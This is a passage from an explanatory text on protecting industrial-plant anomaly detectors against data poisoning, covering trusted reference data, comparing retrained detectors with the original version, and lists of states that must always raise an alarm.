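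A trusted reference set is a smaller collection of records that staff have checked, for example by comparing sensors with hand measurements, and stored where the plant network has no write access. The results for the digits 1 and 7 show the value of such data, since a filter given the true class averages held the error to 4% and one that relied on the log allowed 40%. The clean validation data in Ozbek and colleagues' benchmark served a similar purpose. The set takes skilled work to build and goes out of date as the plant changes, so staff have to renew it without simply copying from the log it is supposed to check.

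### Comparing a new detector with the old ones

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend both continued updates and monitoring for poisoning. To do both, a plant can run each retrained detector and its predecessor on the same reference records before putting the new one into service. Engineers can then inspect every record on which the two disagree.

Comparing each retrained detector only with the previous version would miss a slow attack. In the retraining example, the alarm threshold moved from 2 to 2.81 and then to 3.51. A rule that allows changes of up to 1 would accept both steps, while a comparison with the original detector would show a total shift of 1.51. Testing each version on a reference attack reading of 3 would also expose the problem, because the detector stops flagging that reading after the second retraining.

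Average error rates are a weak test here, because Bhargava's attack got one chosen record accepted while the false-alarm rate usually fell. Engineers could add a list of states that must always raise an alarm, such as an open inlet valve with a full tank and a stopped outlet pump, and reject any detector that accepts one of them. The list protects only against dangers someone thought of. Real drift, such as pump wear, will also change some verdicts, so a person has to decide whether drift or an intruder caused each change.
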